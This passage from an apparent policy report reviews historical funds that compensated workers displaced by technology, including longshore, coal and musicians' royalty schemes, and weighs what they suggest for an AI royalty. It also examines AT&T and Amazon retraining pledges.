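In October 1960, the two sides agreed to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years, which, with $1.5 million already collected, made a fund of $29 million. In return, they could load straight from the pallet, use heavier slings wherever the method of work had changed, and halve the gang in the hold when machines did the lifting. The union could still challenge work it considered too heavy,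 but unless health or safety was at stake, its members had to keep working until the dispute was settled.

The settlement banned layoffs caused by automation. A longshoreman with 25 years' service would also get $7,920 if he retired at 65, or $220 a month for three years if he left at 62, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). At the 1960 basic rate of $2.82 an hour, $7,920 was about a year and a half's pay for 35-hour weeks. At least $11 million of the fund was for a wage guarantee. If the registered men in a port averaged fewer than 140 hours of work in four weeks because of new machines or methods, the fund would make up some of the lost pay.

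The guarantee did not cover work lost to a slump in trade, so the trustees had to distinguish that from work lost to automation. They compared each port's tonnage with its average for 1959 and 1960, and adjusted for any fall before deciding who qualified. An insurer could use a similar method today. If it settles as many claims as before with far fewer clerks' hours, a loss of business cannot explain the drop in hours.

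Employers and the union ran the fund jointly, and either side could take a dispute over its purposes to an arbitrator. If union members stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day, which was almost exactly a day's share of the annual payment.

Employers got a very good deal. Keesling's figures, which come from the employers' association, show how the work changed.

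| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons moved per hour (1960 = 100) | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 100 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 140 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 240 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 561 | $3.31 |

Keesling multiplies the hours that employers saved each year, compared with 1960 productivity, by that year's hourly labour cost. The savings total nearly $4.1 billion by 1977. For 1961 to 1965, they total about $96 million, more than three times the whole fund. This method overstates the employers' net gain, because they also had to buy the machines, and some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Even so, the annual payment was only 4% to 5% of what employers spent on longshore labour.

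The longshoremen did well at first too. Trade grew so fast that they worked more hours in 1966 than in 1960 and hardly needed the wage guarantee. The union voted to share out the unspent money as a bonus of $1,200 for each of 10,000 full-time men, according to *Mechanization on the Waterfront* on the local history site FoundSF. The bonuses totalled about $12 million, close to the amount reserved for the guarantee.

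The 1966 renewal raised the employers' payment to $6.9 million a year and the retirement sum to $13,000, but dropped the income guarantee, which the longshoremen had held while their hours were rising. Union delegates endorsed it by only 52 to 30. By then employers were moving to containers, the standard steel boxes that a crane can lift from ship to truck without anyone handling the goods inside. Hours fell 26% from 1966 levels by 1970 and 55% by 1977, so the longshoremen had given up the guarantee just before they needed it.

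Longshoremen struck in 1971 to win back a pay guarantee, among other demands. Johnston, a labour historian, stresses the anger of younger and more diverse longshoremen who had missed their "share of the machine". The strike closed the ports for 134 days, with a break forced by a court injunction, and won a new guarantee. Fully registered "A" men would get 36 hours' pay a week, and "B" men, with a lower grade of registration, would get 18. But employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year, or about $350 for each of the union's 15,000 members. They planned to fund it partly through a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers had packed near the ports. Freight companies complained, and a federal judge ruled the tax illegal within months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*.

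A version of the guarantee still exists. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* promises a weekly income to registered workers who meet its conditions and cannot find full-time work, including those who lose work to new technology. Although the original agreement lasted less than six years, the protection has continued for more than fifty, with some changes, because the union was there to renegotiate it.

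### Who did the longshore agreement leave out?

The 1960 agreement covered "all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks". That excluded casual workers, who took whatever jobs were left after registered men had chosen, and the B men, who often did the same heavy work as the fully registered A men. Even among the A men, only those with long service received the retirement money. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, a hostile account, objects that the contract benefited one section of the workforce and notes that only men who had started before 1948 could collect the money. The objection is fair about retirement, but it ignores the value of a ban on layoffs.

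The agreement reduced the workforce mainly by not replacing people who left. Between 1960 and 1970, the number of registered ILWU members fell 10%, from 16,002 to 14,381, while the rival union on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts shrank by 35%. Air Freight News takes these figures from a history by Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the ILWU. The comparison suggests that Pacific longshoremen were relatively secure, but it does not isolate the agreement's effect, because the coasts also differed in their trades and rates of growth.

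Much of the loss fell on future longshoremen, whose jobs never opened up. At 1960 productivity, the cargo of 1977 would have taken about 67 million hours to move instead of 12 million, a difference of around 30,000 full-time jobs. Many of those jobs could never have existed, because such slow and expensive ports would have lost trade. But some young men in San Francisco or Seattle would have become longshoremen without the new methods, and they received nothing and had no vote on the agreement.

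### Armour's small experiment

In the 1950s, the meatpacker Armour was closing old slaughterhouses and moving production to more modern plants. In its 1959 contract with two unions, it agreed to finance a committee to study the resulting displacement of workers and try out remedies. Armour paid into the fund based on how much meat it shipped, up to $500,000. SNAC's *Records, 1959-1970*, an archive catalogue, describes a committee of company, union and neutral members. The people it lists include the economist George Shultz, who later became US labor secretary.

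The Armour committee resembles RAISE US more than the longshore fund does. Armour paid the committee to find out which measures worked, while the company's ordinary union contract covered severance pay. The unions gave up no valuable work rules in exchange, and the committee had no power to keep a plant open.

When Armour shut its Oklahoma City plant, the committee offered retraining to 431 of the workers, and 170 responded. Testers judged that 60 of them showed real promise. These figures come from the economist Arnold Weber's early-1960s essay *How to Retrain the Unemployed*. Weber does not say how many of the 60 found work in their new trades, but even if all of them did, the project placed only 14% of the workers offered retraining.

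Weber, who was then running the committee's retraining programme in Fort Worth, blamed the terms of the offer, whereas many people at the time concluded that the unemployed did not want retraining. The committee paid the first $60 of a course and half of the rest, up to a total of $150. A worker who chose a $400 course had to find $250 while out of work, with no assurance of a job at the end. At those rates, the committee could have paid at most $9,000 in course fees for all 60 people, less than 2% of the fund's limit.

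Weber also questioned how applicants were selected for retraining. The state employment service concluded that more than 100 applicants, some with up to 20 years at Armour, could not benefit from any instruction and should look for work as labourers. Yet the courses included typing, upholstery, welding and cake decorating, which hardly required unusual ability. Weber had a reason to defend retraining, but this criticism is convincing, because a programme that turns away the people least likely to find work will look more successful than it is.

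A state project in Bridgeport, Connecticut, shows how large that effect can be. It considered 2,143 people for a course in machine-shop skills and admitted 143. At the last count, 57 had finished and 53 of those had jobs, so government observers called it a success. Those 53 were 93% of the people who finished, but 2.5% of those considered. Neither figure has a comparison group, but the second gives a better idea of how many people such a scheme can help.

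Cash was much more popular than retraining. In 1960 General Electric began offering workers facing permanent layoff a choice between retraining on almost full pay and a generous lump sum. About 1,700 people had to choose by August 1961, and nearly all took the lump sum. They may have needed the money at once, or doubted that a course would lead to a job. Their choice suggests that companies which fund courses but offer no income are not giving workers what they would pick, though it doesn't prove that retraining has no value.

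A union can have a seat on a training body without sharing in the decision to cut jobs. At Ford's Milpitas plant in the 1980s, joint retraining made the closure less of a political fight but did not reverse it, according to *Rethinking Employee Retraining* (2026), published by LAWCHA, an association of labour historians. Similarly, Armour's unions could help decide who took a welding course, but the slaughterhouse still closed.

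### Coal's royalty on every ton

The coal fund was far larger and had a simpler formula, under which companies paid a set amount for each ton of coal they dug. It began in 1946, when 400,000 miners went on strike and President Truman seized the mines to keep the economy running. His interior secretary, Julius Krug, signed a contract with John L. Lewis, head of the United Mine Workers of America, that created a welfare and retirement fund. Companies at first paid five cents a ton, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago*. The rate had reached 40 cents by October 1952, according to Facing South's *The Rise and Fall of the UMW Fund*.

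John L. Lewis, the miners' union leader, had long accepted mechanisation because he preferred a smaller number of well-paid miners to a larger number of poor ones. After a national contract in 1950, the union gave the big companies many years without a national strike, but it did not give up specific rules in return for the fund, as the longshoremen did for theirs. The fund paid pensions and gave miners and their families medical care that many coal towns had never had.

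Unlike a tax on wages, a royalty on output doesn't bring in less money when machines replace workers but output stays the same. Suppose 1,000 miners dig a million tons of coal a year. At 40 cents a ton, the company pays $400,000, or $400 per miner. If machines allow 500 miners to dig the same amount, the company still pays $400,000, or $800 per remaining miner. But royalty income falls when demand does. If customers switch to oil and output drops by a fifth, the fund loses $80,000 a year when more miners need help.

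Coal mining lost jobs in the 1950s both because output fell and because machines replaced workers. According to Bureau of Mines figures, employment in soft-coal mines fell 59%, from about 416,000 in 1950 to 169,000 in 1960, while output dropped by about a fifth. Output later recovered, but most of the jobs did not return. E&E News' *A battle victory for coal unions facing an energy war* describes production growing over the longer run while machines and conveyor belts cut the workforce in half.

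The fund also made union coal more expensive than non-union coal, so mines that did not sign the contract could undercut those that did. The trade magazine Coal Age reported in 1965 that the union's share of soft-coal tonnage had fallen from a peak of nearly 90% to between 70% and 75%, and blamed this largely on the cost of union benefits, especially the 40-cent royalty. If only some employers join an AI fund, those outside it could undercut them in the same way.

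When money ran short around 1960, the trustees cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75. They also withdrew medical cards from miners who had been out of work for more than a year, and later from those whose employers had stopped paying the royalty. Miners who had lost their jobs therefore lost their benefits before those still working. The trustees had few good options, because the fund paid benefits out of current royalties. *Further experience of the UMWA welfare and retirement fund*, an analysis of its finances, notes that the fund was not actuarially funded, meaning that it had not set aside enough money to cover the benefits it expected to pay.

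Keeping control of a fund away from the companies that pay for it is useful, but the people who take control can have conflicting interests too. The companies did not control this money. John L. Lewis chaired the three trustees, and his close associate Josephine Roche ran the fund. In 1971 a federal judge found that the trustees had broken their legal duty by leaving tens of millions of dollars in accounts that earned no interest, at a bank the union owned. This helped the bank, and therefore the union, at the expense of sick and retired miners.

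### The Coal Act and Patriot Coal

By the 1980s the coal industry had many pensioners and fewer companies paying for them. New contracts had made individual employers responsible for many retirees' health care. When an employer closed or left the industry, its retirees became "orphans" whose costs fell on the remaining companies, which gave those companies a reason to leave too. Workers at the Pittston coal company began a bitter strike in 1989 after it stopped paying for some retirees' health care. The federal government appointed a commission to look for a solution.

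Congress responded with the Coal Industry Retiree Health Benefit Act of 1992, or Coal Act. The Social Security Administration assigned each eligible retiree to a former employer or, if that employer no longer existed, to a surviving related company. That company had to pay an annual premium for the retiree's health care, even if it no longer mined coal. Money from other coal funds helped cover retirees with no surviving employer. The act made benefits promised in an expiring contract a legal duty, but only for miners who had retired by the end of September 1994.

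The Supreme Court limited that duty in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), ruling that Congress could not impose these premiums on a company that had left coal mining in 1965, decades before the act. The justices did not agree on a single reason, but the decision makes it risky to bill companies only after they have caused the damage. A law that sets the charge in advance would not face the same objection.

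Patriot Coal's bankruptcy later tested the promises that the Coal Act did not cover. Peabody Energy, one of the largest coal companies, created Patriot in 2007 by spinning off many of its unionised mines, along with their obligations to retirees. Patriot then bought a company that held former Arch Coal mines. Most of the retirees it became responsible for had never worked for Patriot. When coal prices fell, it filed for bankruptcy in July 2012 with retiree health obligations of about $1.6 billion.

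In May 2013 a bankruptcy judge allowed Patriot to replace its contractual health benefits with a trust that would have much less money. The union accused Peabody of designing Patriot to fail. Peabody said Patriot had been sound when it became independent and that the market had ruined it. After protests and lawsuits, Peabody agreed to pay $310 million towards the retirees' care, about a fifth of the original obligation. Patriot went bankrupt again in 2015.

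The federal government eventually took on most of the cost. In 2017 Congress permanently funded health care for more than 22,000 retired miners and dependants whose employers had gone bankrupt. Lorraine Lewis (2019) testified for the trustees of the miners' plans in favour of a bill to raise the limit on federal transfers from $490 million to $750 million a year, so that the money could also support pensions. Congress adopted the higher limit in December 2019. The Heritage Foundation objected that the 1946 agreement had never included a lasting federal promise. That is a reasonable reading of the contract, but taxpayers now pay for benefits that the coal industry once agreed to provide.

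A statute does not fully protect workers from bankruptcy either. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld an order that let another coal company, Walter Energy, stop paying its Coal Act premiums so that it could sell its mines. If an AI developer or insurer promised twenty years of support, workers would be safer if it paid the money into a separate trust at the start. Annual payments would depend on the finances of whichever company held the obligation at the time, which might not be the company that made the promise.

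### What bargaining power bought

| | Pacific longshore | Armour | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Shipping employers | Armour | Coal companies that signed the union contract |
| Formula | $5 million a year, later $6.9 million | A charge on meat shipped, up to $500,000 | 5 cents a ton, later 40 cents |
| What workers gave up | Rules on loads, handling and gang size | No major work rules | Resistance to mechanisation |
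| Who controlled the money | Employers and union jointly, with an arbitrator | Company, unions and neutral members | Three trustees, in practice led by the union |
| Who gained most | Older, fully registered men | A few retrained workers, and researchers | Pensioners, and miners still in work |
| Who missed out | B men, casuals and future workers | Most workers at closed plants | Unemployed miners, and later retirees of bankrupt companies |

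The size of each fund depended more on what the union could withhold than on how much the workers stood to lose. Longshoremen could stop every ship on the coast, and employers needed their consent to abolish the old rules. Miners could leave much of the country short of fuel. Armour's workers faced losses at least as serious, but they had little bargaining power because the company could close a slaughterhouse without their consent. An employer that wants goodwill but doesn't need the union's consent is likely to agree to a fund that pays for a study.

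Bargaining also made the promises more durable. The longshoremen lost their guarantee and then won another, while the miners' union kept pressing Congress long after most of its members had left the mines. Retirees could sue the coal trustees because the law gave them rights as beneficiaries. The recipients of a company's voluntary programme normally have no organisation to fight for them.

Few workers exposed to AI have comparable power. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, and an insurer rarely needs its clerks' agreement before it buys software. Some workers control a step that the employer cannot skip, such as a licensed professional's signature, and may be able to trade their cooperation for money or job guarantees. Their best chance is before the employer has finished automating. AI developers are harder for unions to pressure than employers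 are. A clerks' union could strike against the insurer, but it would have no contract with Anthropic or OpenAI to enforce.

None of the three funds measured its results against a comparison group, but their eligibility rules show whom they excluded. Each required a past or present job, usually a long-held one, because the people doing the bargaining held such jobs and had given up something to get the money. A graduate who cannot get a first programming job would have received nothing. To reach that graduate, a fund would need to admit people with no work history in the occupation, and its governing body would need members with a reason to spend money on them.

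## Have makers of labour-replacing technology ever paid the workers it displaced?

The companies that adopted the technology paid for the longshore, meatpacking and coal funds. Two mid-twentieth-century American cases are closer precedents for AI developers because the makers of the technology paid. From 1943, record companies paid a royalty on each record to create work for musicians, and the fund that grew out of it still exists. U.S. Industries, which made an early factory robot, paid a charge on each robot it sold, but left the robot business within a few years.

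### How musicians won a royalty

Cinemas hired musicians to accompany silent films, and radio stations hired them to play on air. Sound films and better records destroyed many of these jobs in the 1920s and 1930s. Musicians had no legal claim on the recordings that replaced them, because the Copyright Act of 1909 gave rights in mechanical reproductions to composers but not to performers, according to a history by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022). Their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), began licensing record companies in 1938 to keep records out of commercial use, but a court ruled that the union could not enforce this limit (Leiter, *The Musicians and Petrillo*, 1953).

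In August 1942, roughly 136,000 members of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) stopped making records, according to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022). Six months later, the union proposed that companies pay a fee on each record into a fund to reduce unemployment among musicians. AFM Local 802's *the silence was deafening* describes this as a novel request for employers to share responsibility for the effects of technology. The companies refused to support musicians they had never employed, or to pay into a fund that the union could spend as it liked. AI developers could raise the same objections.

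The strike took a long time to work. Record companies had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press anyway. Decca gave in first, in September 1943. As shellac supplies recovered, Decca recorded almost all the new songs while its main rivals, Columbia and RCA Victor, could not. The violinist Jascha Heifetz ended an exclusive contract with RCA Victor and signed with Decca, and other stars seemed likely to follow. James Petrillo, the union's president, turned down an appeal from President Roosevelt to end the strike, and the two companies signed in November 1944. Both belonged to groups that owned radio networks, and they had feared the union would demand similar payments from broadcasters.

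The fee rose from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record (0.7% of the price) to five cents on a two-dollar record (2.5%), and stayed at 2.5% for more expensive records. Overall, the companies paid about 1% of retail prices, according to Gignoux, a federal judge who reviewed the scheme in 1959. About 600 companies eventually signed contracts, which let the union inspect their books.

Petrillo publicly predicted that the royalty would raise $4 million a year (Motion Picture Herald, 1944), but by the end of 1947 it had raised about $4.5 million in total, or $33 for each of the union's 136,000 members. The union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts, and divided it among its 700 local branches by number of members, regardless of how many had lost their jobs.

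Leiter calls the royalty an impressive victory, but notes that the union gave up one of its main aims to get it. Petrillo had wanted radio stations to hire more musicians. The royalty paid for some live music, but it gave stations no reason to hire musicians themselves. They could play records as before, and the settlement cost them nothing because record prices did not rise. In 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed AM stations employed musicians year-round.

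### An independent trustee takes over

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 barred employers from giving money to their employees' representatives. It made an exception for welfare funds that employers and unions controlled equally, but these could benefit only employees of the companies that paid into them. Most displaced musicians had never worked for a record company. The companies stopped paying the royalty at the end of 1947, and on 1 January 1948 the musicians stopped recording again.

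After almost a year, the two sides agreed that the money would go to an independent trustee, who would spend it on free public concerts. The companies would choose the first trustee, and the US labor secretary would appoint any successors. Before signing, the companies sought approval from the Attorney General, the Labor Department and Senator Robert Taft, who had co-written the 1947 act.

The companies chose Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had negotiated with the union on behalf of radio stations in 1937. According to Wolf's *Who Paid for All those Free Concerts…?*, Rosenbaum was also a director of the Philadelphia Orchestra's governing association and was married to the orchestra's principal harpist, a union member. The companies therefore appointed someone from their own side whom the union could trust. They could not replace him with someone more compliant, because the government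 would choose any successor.

Twice a year, Rosenbaum told each union branch how much the trust would spend in its area, and the branch suggested concerts. He approved those that met the trust's terms, and a union representative certified them. After each concert he posted a cheque to every player, so the union never handled the money. The trust paid union rates, but non-members could play too.

The trust was much easier to enforce than any of the 2026 AI pledges. If a company stopped paying, the union could suspend their labour contract, leaving the company without musicians. The union could also audit the company's books to check that the payments matched its sales.

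Record companies paid in more than $23 million over the first ten years. According to Gignoux, Rosenbaum had spent nearly $16 million of this on more than 147,000 performances, making over 1.35 million payments to musicians. Another $4.75 million was due to be paid out by June 1959, and administration had cost about $1.3 million.

The American Federation of Musicians says its fund became the largest single employer of live musicians in the world. But the average payment was about $12, for an occasional concert rather than a steady job. By Leiter's figures, musicians on the permanent staff of radio stations earned about $4,400 each in 1949. The trust's average income of $2.3 million a year would have paid for only about 520 such jobs. The number of performances also doesn't show how much work the trust added, since towns and charities might have paid for some of the concerts themselves.

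### Who benefited?

Shareholders in four record companies sued to stop the payments, arguing that the trustee was really a representative of the union. Gignoux rejected the claim, finding that Rosenbaum had used independent judgement throughout. Still, the union's branches strongly influenced who got work, because they suggested the concerts. Rosenbaum had asked the Red Cross, Rotary clubs and other groups to help, but none of them wanted to find suitable projects in hundreds of areas.

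In 1943, before the royalty money was available, the union spent over $100,000 on free concerts by leading symphony orchestras. Some members objected that the money should have gone to unemployed musicians instead of players who already earned high wages. The trust had a similar weakness. It did not require musicians to show that they had lost work, and it hired only those who could perform in public, so a cinema pianist who had given up music for a factory job would have received nothing.

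The most serious revolt came from the musicians who made the recordings. In the 1950s, studio players in Los Angeles complained that the trust was giving other people money that their work had earned. Led by the trumpeter Cecil Read, they formed a rival union in 1958. The AFM later negotiated a separate fund for people who play on recordings, now called the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund. Studio musicians had a reasonable claim to a share of record sales, but of all musicians, recording had harmed them least.

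The trust's income depended on record sales. It received $270,000 in its first year, and in 2004 it sponsored 11,000 performances and paid musicians $10 million, according to AFM Local 655's *A Brief History of the Music Performance Fund*. Adjusted for inflation, the 2004 payment was somewhat less than the trust had paid in a typical year of the 1950s. US recorded-music revenue then fell by almost half over the following decade, as people switched from CDs to downloads and streaming.

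The Music Performance Trust Fund's recent announcements suggest that it is now much smaller. They list a $1.1 million round of grants and $150,000 for music scholarships in 2026, though these are not annual totals. The fund's *Our Mission* describes free concerts and music education for the public. It does not mention displaced musicians, which is understandable because the cinema players of the 1920s are long dead. The fund has outlasted its original purpose, and it never had a rule tying its money to lost jobs.

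### The robot maker's dues

The second example is much smaller, and little of its history is easy to find. In 1959 U.S. Industries introduced the TransfeRobot, a programmable machine that moved and assembled small parts. Its inventor, Edwin Shelley, estimated that it could displace at least three million workers. According to Noble's *Forces of Production* (2011), the company paid "dues" on each machine it sold to the American Foundation on Automation and Employment, which was meant to retrain workers. Noble does not give the amount per machine.

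John Snyder, the company's president, founded and chaired the foundation jointly with Al Hayes, the head of the machinists' union. UAW Solidarity, the car workers' union paper, reported that Snyder pleaded with a Senate committee for government to take on a larger role. Snyder said that neither U.S. Industries nor its competitors had the resources "to bear the full burden".

Snyder also claimed that automation was replacing 40,000 workers a week. The Detroit Free Press found no reliable figures behind this, but the claim helps explain Snyder's appeal to the Senate. If the number was right, giving each worker the $150 that Armour's committee offered for retraining would have cost $6 million a week.

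U.S. Industries left the robot business in 1963 for financial reasons, which ended the dues from new TransfeRobots. Snyder had died by mid-1965. The foundation survived for a while under its executive director, the labour mediator Theodore Kheel, and bought a house in Manhattan in 1967, according to the New York Preservation Archive Project's *Our Collections*. It is unclear how many workers it retrained, if any, or when it closed. Its history shows that a manufacturer was once willing to pay dues on each machine, but does not establish that the payments helped anyone.

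### Could AI developers pay a royalty?

A royalty on AI sales would be fairly easy to collect. The musicians' union dealt with about 600 companies, whereas a few large developers sell most commercial AI, and they already measure use to bill their customers. But some AI models are free to download, and a firm that ran one on its own computers would pay no royalty. The musicians faced a similar problem during their 1948 strike, when imports and records by anonymous players increased.

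Matching the payments to the harm is much harder. A family that bought a record to play at home probably put nobody out of work, but its copy carried the same royalty as one that a radio station could use to replace a band. The AFM had never objected to records for home use, yet these sales helped to fund the trust. Similarly, a 1% royalty on AI would collect $10,000 from a $1 million sale whether a hospital used the AI to help nurses write notes or an insurer used it to replace clerks.

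Suppose the insurer pays the developer $40,000 a year for each clerk it replaces, as in the earlier example. Its $1 million then replaces 25 clerks. If each takes a job that pays $15,000 less, together they lose $375,000 a year. The royalty from both customers comes to $20,000, or $800 per clerk. However, a royalty spreads the cost over all the developer's customers, so the rate could be low if few of them replaced workers.

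| Share of AI spending that replaces workers | Royalty on all sales needed to cover their lost pay |
|---|---|
| All | 37.5% |
| Half | 18.8% |
| A tenth | 3.8% |
| A hundredth | 0.4% |

These rates leave out any time the clerks spend unemployed. They also depend on the money going only to displaced workers, which the musicians' trust never required. If it went to everyone in an affected occupation, including those who had kept their jobs, the royalty would have to be much higher. A fund could collect a simple royalty on sales and still use careful rules to choose recipients by their losses.

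How much a royalty raises also depends on how it is calculated. If the price of replacing one clerk falls from $40,000 to $4,000 a year, a 1% royalty brings in $40 instead of $400, though the clerk loses just as much. A fixed charge per unit of use, like the coal royalty on each ton or the token taxes some people now propose, would not fall with the price. But if newer systems needed fewer units to do the same job, the charge would raise less.

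Getting developers to agree is harder. Record companies resisted the royalty for over a year, and paid because they could not make most new records without the union's members. The AFM represented both the musicians who made records and those whom records replaced, so the first group could strike on behalf of the second. AI developers also depend on other people, such as the writers whose work they use to train models and the experts who check the answers. But these writers and experts are not in a union with the claims clerks, so they have little reason to strike on the clerks' behalf.

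## What came of large corporate retraining pledges?

Many large employers have promised training without the kind of union pressure that made record companies pay, so they chose their own targets, courses and measures of success. Most of these promises cover staff the company hopes to keep. Training can protect those people if the company then moves them into jobs it would otherwise have filled from outside. Workers it has already dismissed need other things, such as time, money and a way into another firm. AT&T and Amazon mostly trained people who were staying, while the Finnish phone maker Nokia helped people leave. The training centres that US carmakers ran with their union did some of both.

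### AT&T's plan to retrain 100,000 people

In 2013 the US telecoms company AT&T calculated that 100,000 of its 240,000 employees were in roles it would probably not need in ten years. It was replacing specialised network equipment with software that runs on ordinary computers. Only about half the staff in its technology division had training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and it expected that 95% would need such training by 2020. AT&T (2016) wrote that instead of hiring wholesale from outside, it "chose to place a bet on reskilling our people". *Can AT&T Retrain 100,000 People?* (Pressman, 2017) describes a plan to prepare that many employees for new jobs by 2020, at a cost of more than $1 billion.

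AT&T began by telling employees which jobs had a future. It merged 2,000 job titles into far fewer, listed the skills each one required, and built a website where staff could see whether a type of job was growing and what it paid. They could then take short online courses, try out a new role as an intern, or study for an online master's degree at the company's expense. Some workers with about three years left asked to stay on the old technology until it disappeared, and Palmer, then AT&T's chief learning officer, welcomed their honesty. No college or government agency could have given people such specific information about their own jobs.

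Palmer put the cost at $250 million a year, plus more than $30 million in tuition aid, or about $1,000 for each of the 273,000 employees AT&T had by then. Workers also gave up their own time. Nathaniel Meyer, a network technician whose office was slowly emptying, became a data scientist after studying at night and at weekends with two small children at home. The sociologist Katherine Newman called the scheme "impressive in a not altogether happy way", since employees with no free time for courses might find their jobs disappearing.

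Participation was high. According to Pressman, 140,000 people were preparing for a new role in some way, and employees had completed more than 2.5 million short courses, most of which took a few hours or less. Employees earned a virtual badge for finishing a set of courses, and about 57,000 of them, a fifth of the workforce, had at least one.

The figures for job moves are rougher. Pressman reports that AT&T filled more than 40% of 40,000 vacancies internally in 2016, or at least 16,000. Palmer's figures imply about 25,000 a year, half of 50,000 vacancies. Neither source gives the share filled internally before the programme began, and many of these moves must have been ordinary promotions.

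Meanwhile AT&T's workforce, excluding people who joined through acquisitions, fell 15%, from 254,000 at the end of 2017 to about 216,000 at the end of 2019. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the main telecoms union, compiled these figures from company reports in *AT&T Cuts More Than 37,000 Family Supporting Jobs* (2020), and later raised the total loss from 37,818 jobs to 52,388. In 2020, the year AT&T had planned to finish its retraining, the company confirmed more cuts and told Light Reading that it was closing shops because customers had moved online. It had 133,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to PhoneArena (2026), though part of that fall comes from its separation from businesses such as the satellite broadcaster DirecTV.

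These figures do not prove that the retraining failed. The union had a dispute with the company, its totals include people who retired or quit, and AT&T might have cut even more jobs without the courses. But Speed Matters' *Report on AT&T reveals thousands of layoffs* also describes the union's complaint that AT&T was handing customer service and network maintenance to low-wage contractors. Channel Futures' *AT&T Quickly Responds to Scathing CWA Report* gives the union's count of more than 16,000 call-centre jobs eliminated in seven years. A data science course cannot save a call-centre job if the company would rather have a lower-paid contractor answer the phone.

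AT&T does not seem to have published how many of the 100,000 people in declining roles had new jobs at the company by 2020, the figure that would show whether its retraining pledge worked.

### Why completions cannot show an effect

Palmer reports one result that suggests the training worked but does not prove it. Among internal applicants for technology management jobs, those who had completed training were twice as likely to get one as those who had not. But employees chose whether to train, and, as with Google's certificates, the more ambitious ones were probably more likely to do so.

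Suppose 1,000 employees apply for new jobs. The 400 ambitious ones each have a 30% chance of success and the other 600 have a 10% chance, whether or not they take a course.

| | Took a course | Did not take a course |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious applicants | 350 | 50 |
| Other applicants | 150 | 450 |
| Number who got a new job | 120 of 500 (24%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

The people who took a course did twice as well, even though the course had no effect. Completion counts are even weaker evidence that a course works, because they do not record who got a job.

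AT&T could have learned more about the effects of its retraining at little cost, because it already recorded who took which courses and who moved to which job. It could have allocated scarce internships by lottery, or opened some courses in Texas a year before opening them in California.

Even such an experiment could overstate the benefit to the workforce as a whole. If AT&T was going to fill 20,000 vacancies with existing employees anyway, a course that helps one employee get one of those jobs keeps a colleague from getting it. Training reduces displacement only if it leads the company to fill more vacancies internally or dismiss fewer people.

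### Amazon's growing totals

Amazon promised in 2019 to spend $700 million on training 100,000 US employees by 2025 for better-paid jobs, at the company or elsewhere. Two years later Amazon (2021) raised the pledge to $1.2 billion and 300,000 people, which cut the budget per person from $7,000 to $4,000.

Amazon has since reported progress in several different ways.

| When | Number of employees | What Amazon counted |
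|---|---|---|
| After one year | 15,000 | People who had enrolled |
| 2021 | 70,000 | People who had participated |
| Around mid-2025 | 350,000 in the US | People to whom it had provided training "opportunities" |
| October 2025 | 700,000, including 425,000 in the US | People it had "upskilled" |

By its own measures, Amazon kept its promise. It says it has invested more than $1.2 billion, and its US total beat the 2021 goal of 300,000 people by 42%. In October 2025 it announced that it had beaten its target more than seven times over, but this exaggerated the result by comparing a worldwide total with the original US goal of 100,000. None of these figures shows how many people finished a course or moved to a better-paid job, which was the purpose of the pledge.

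Amazon's tuition scheme for hourly staff, Career Choice, has helped more than 8,000 US employees earn a high-school equivalency certificate and more than 2,000 earn a diploma, according to HR Grapevine (2025). Another 25,000 have taken English courses. Amazon pays the tuition in advance, even for people who then leave, which helps anyone whose job it may later automate.

On 23 October 2025 Amazon announced a new $2.5 billion training programme and said it would open Career Choice, its best-known training benefit, to salaried staff in the United States. Less than a week later it announced 14,000 corporate job cuts, as HR Dive reported, and in January 2026 it announced about 16,000 more. Salaried employees who lost their jobs in the first round therefore had almost no chance to use Career Choice. They could not easily start a course after leaving either, because only employees in eligible jobs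 can draw on the benefit's annual funding. Amazon said it would favour them for its open positions, but it is unclear how many it placed.

Amazon's figures for training and job cuts can both be accurate because they mostly cover different people. Warehouse workers took courses, while managers and office staff lost their jobs. A company that wanted to be judged on displacement would publish a figure linking the two, such as the share of workers in eliminated jobs whom it moved to other roles.

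### Who checked the Pledge to America's Workers?

In July 2018 the Trump administration asked companies and trade groups to sign a Pledge to America's Workers. The pledge, reproduced in the Florida Chamber of Commerce's *Our Pledge to America's Workers*, committed them to creating "enhanced career opportunities" over five years through apprenticeships, continuing education, on-the-job training and re-skilling. Signatories had promised 6.3 million places by the end of October 2018, and by September 2019 more than 350 signatories had promised 13.8 million.

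Ivanka Trump, who led the effort, described the first of those totals as "6.3 million new jobs", but it counted training places. Many of the largest signatories told CNN (2018) that their numbers largely came from programmes they had already planned. Walmart's million places matched the rate at which it had trained people since 2016. FedEx included its longstanding tuition benefit in its 512,000. The Associated General Contractors, a construction trade group, pledged 172,500 places that combined apprenticeships with safety courses, all of which it would have provided anyway.

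At least one group promised a large increase. IPC, which represents electronics manufacturers, pledged to certify a million people over five years. It normally certified about 55,000 a year, or 275,000 over the same period, so up to 725,000 places were additional if it delivered. Its chief executive said the pledge had helped IPC to "step up", but that the tight job market would have produced some of the growth anyway. The White House told CNN it had not wanted to exclude companies with existing programmes. Including them is fair to employers who were already training people, but it means we can't tell from the total what the pledge achieved.

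Federal money paid for some of the training places, although Larry Kudlow, the president's economic adviser, said they involved "no government money". The Associated General Contractors trained 700 workers a year with a federal safety grant that the White House was proposing to abolish.

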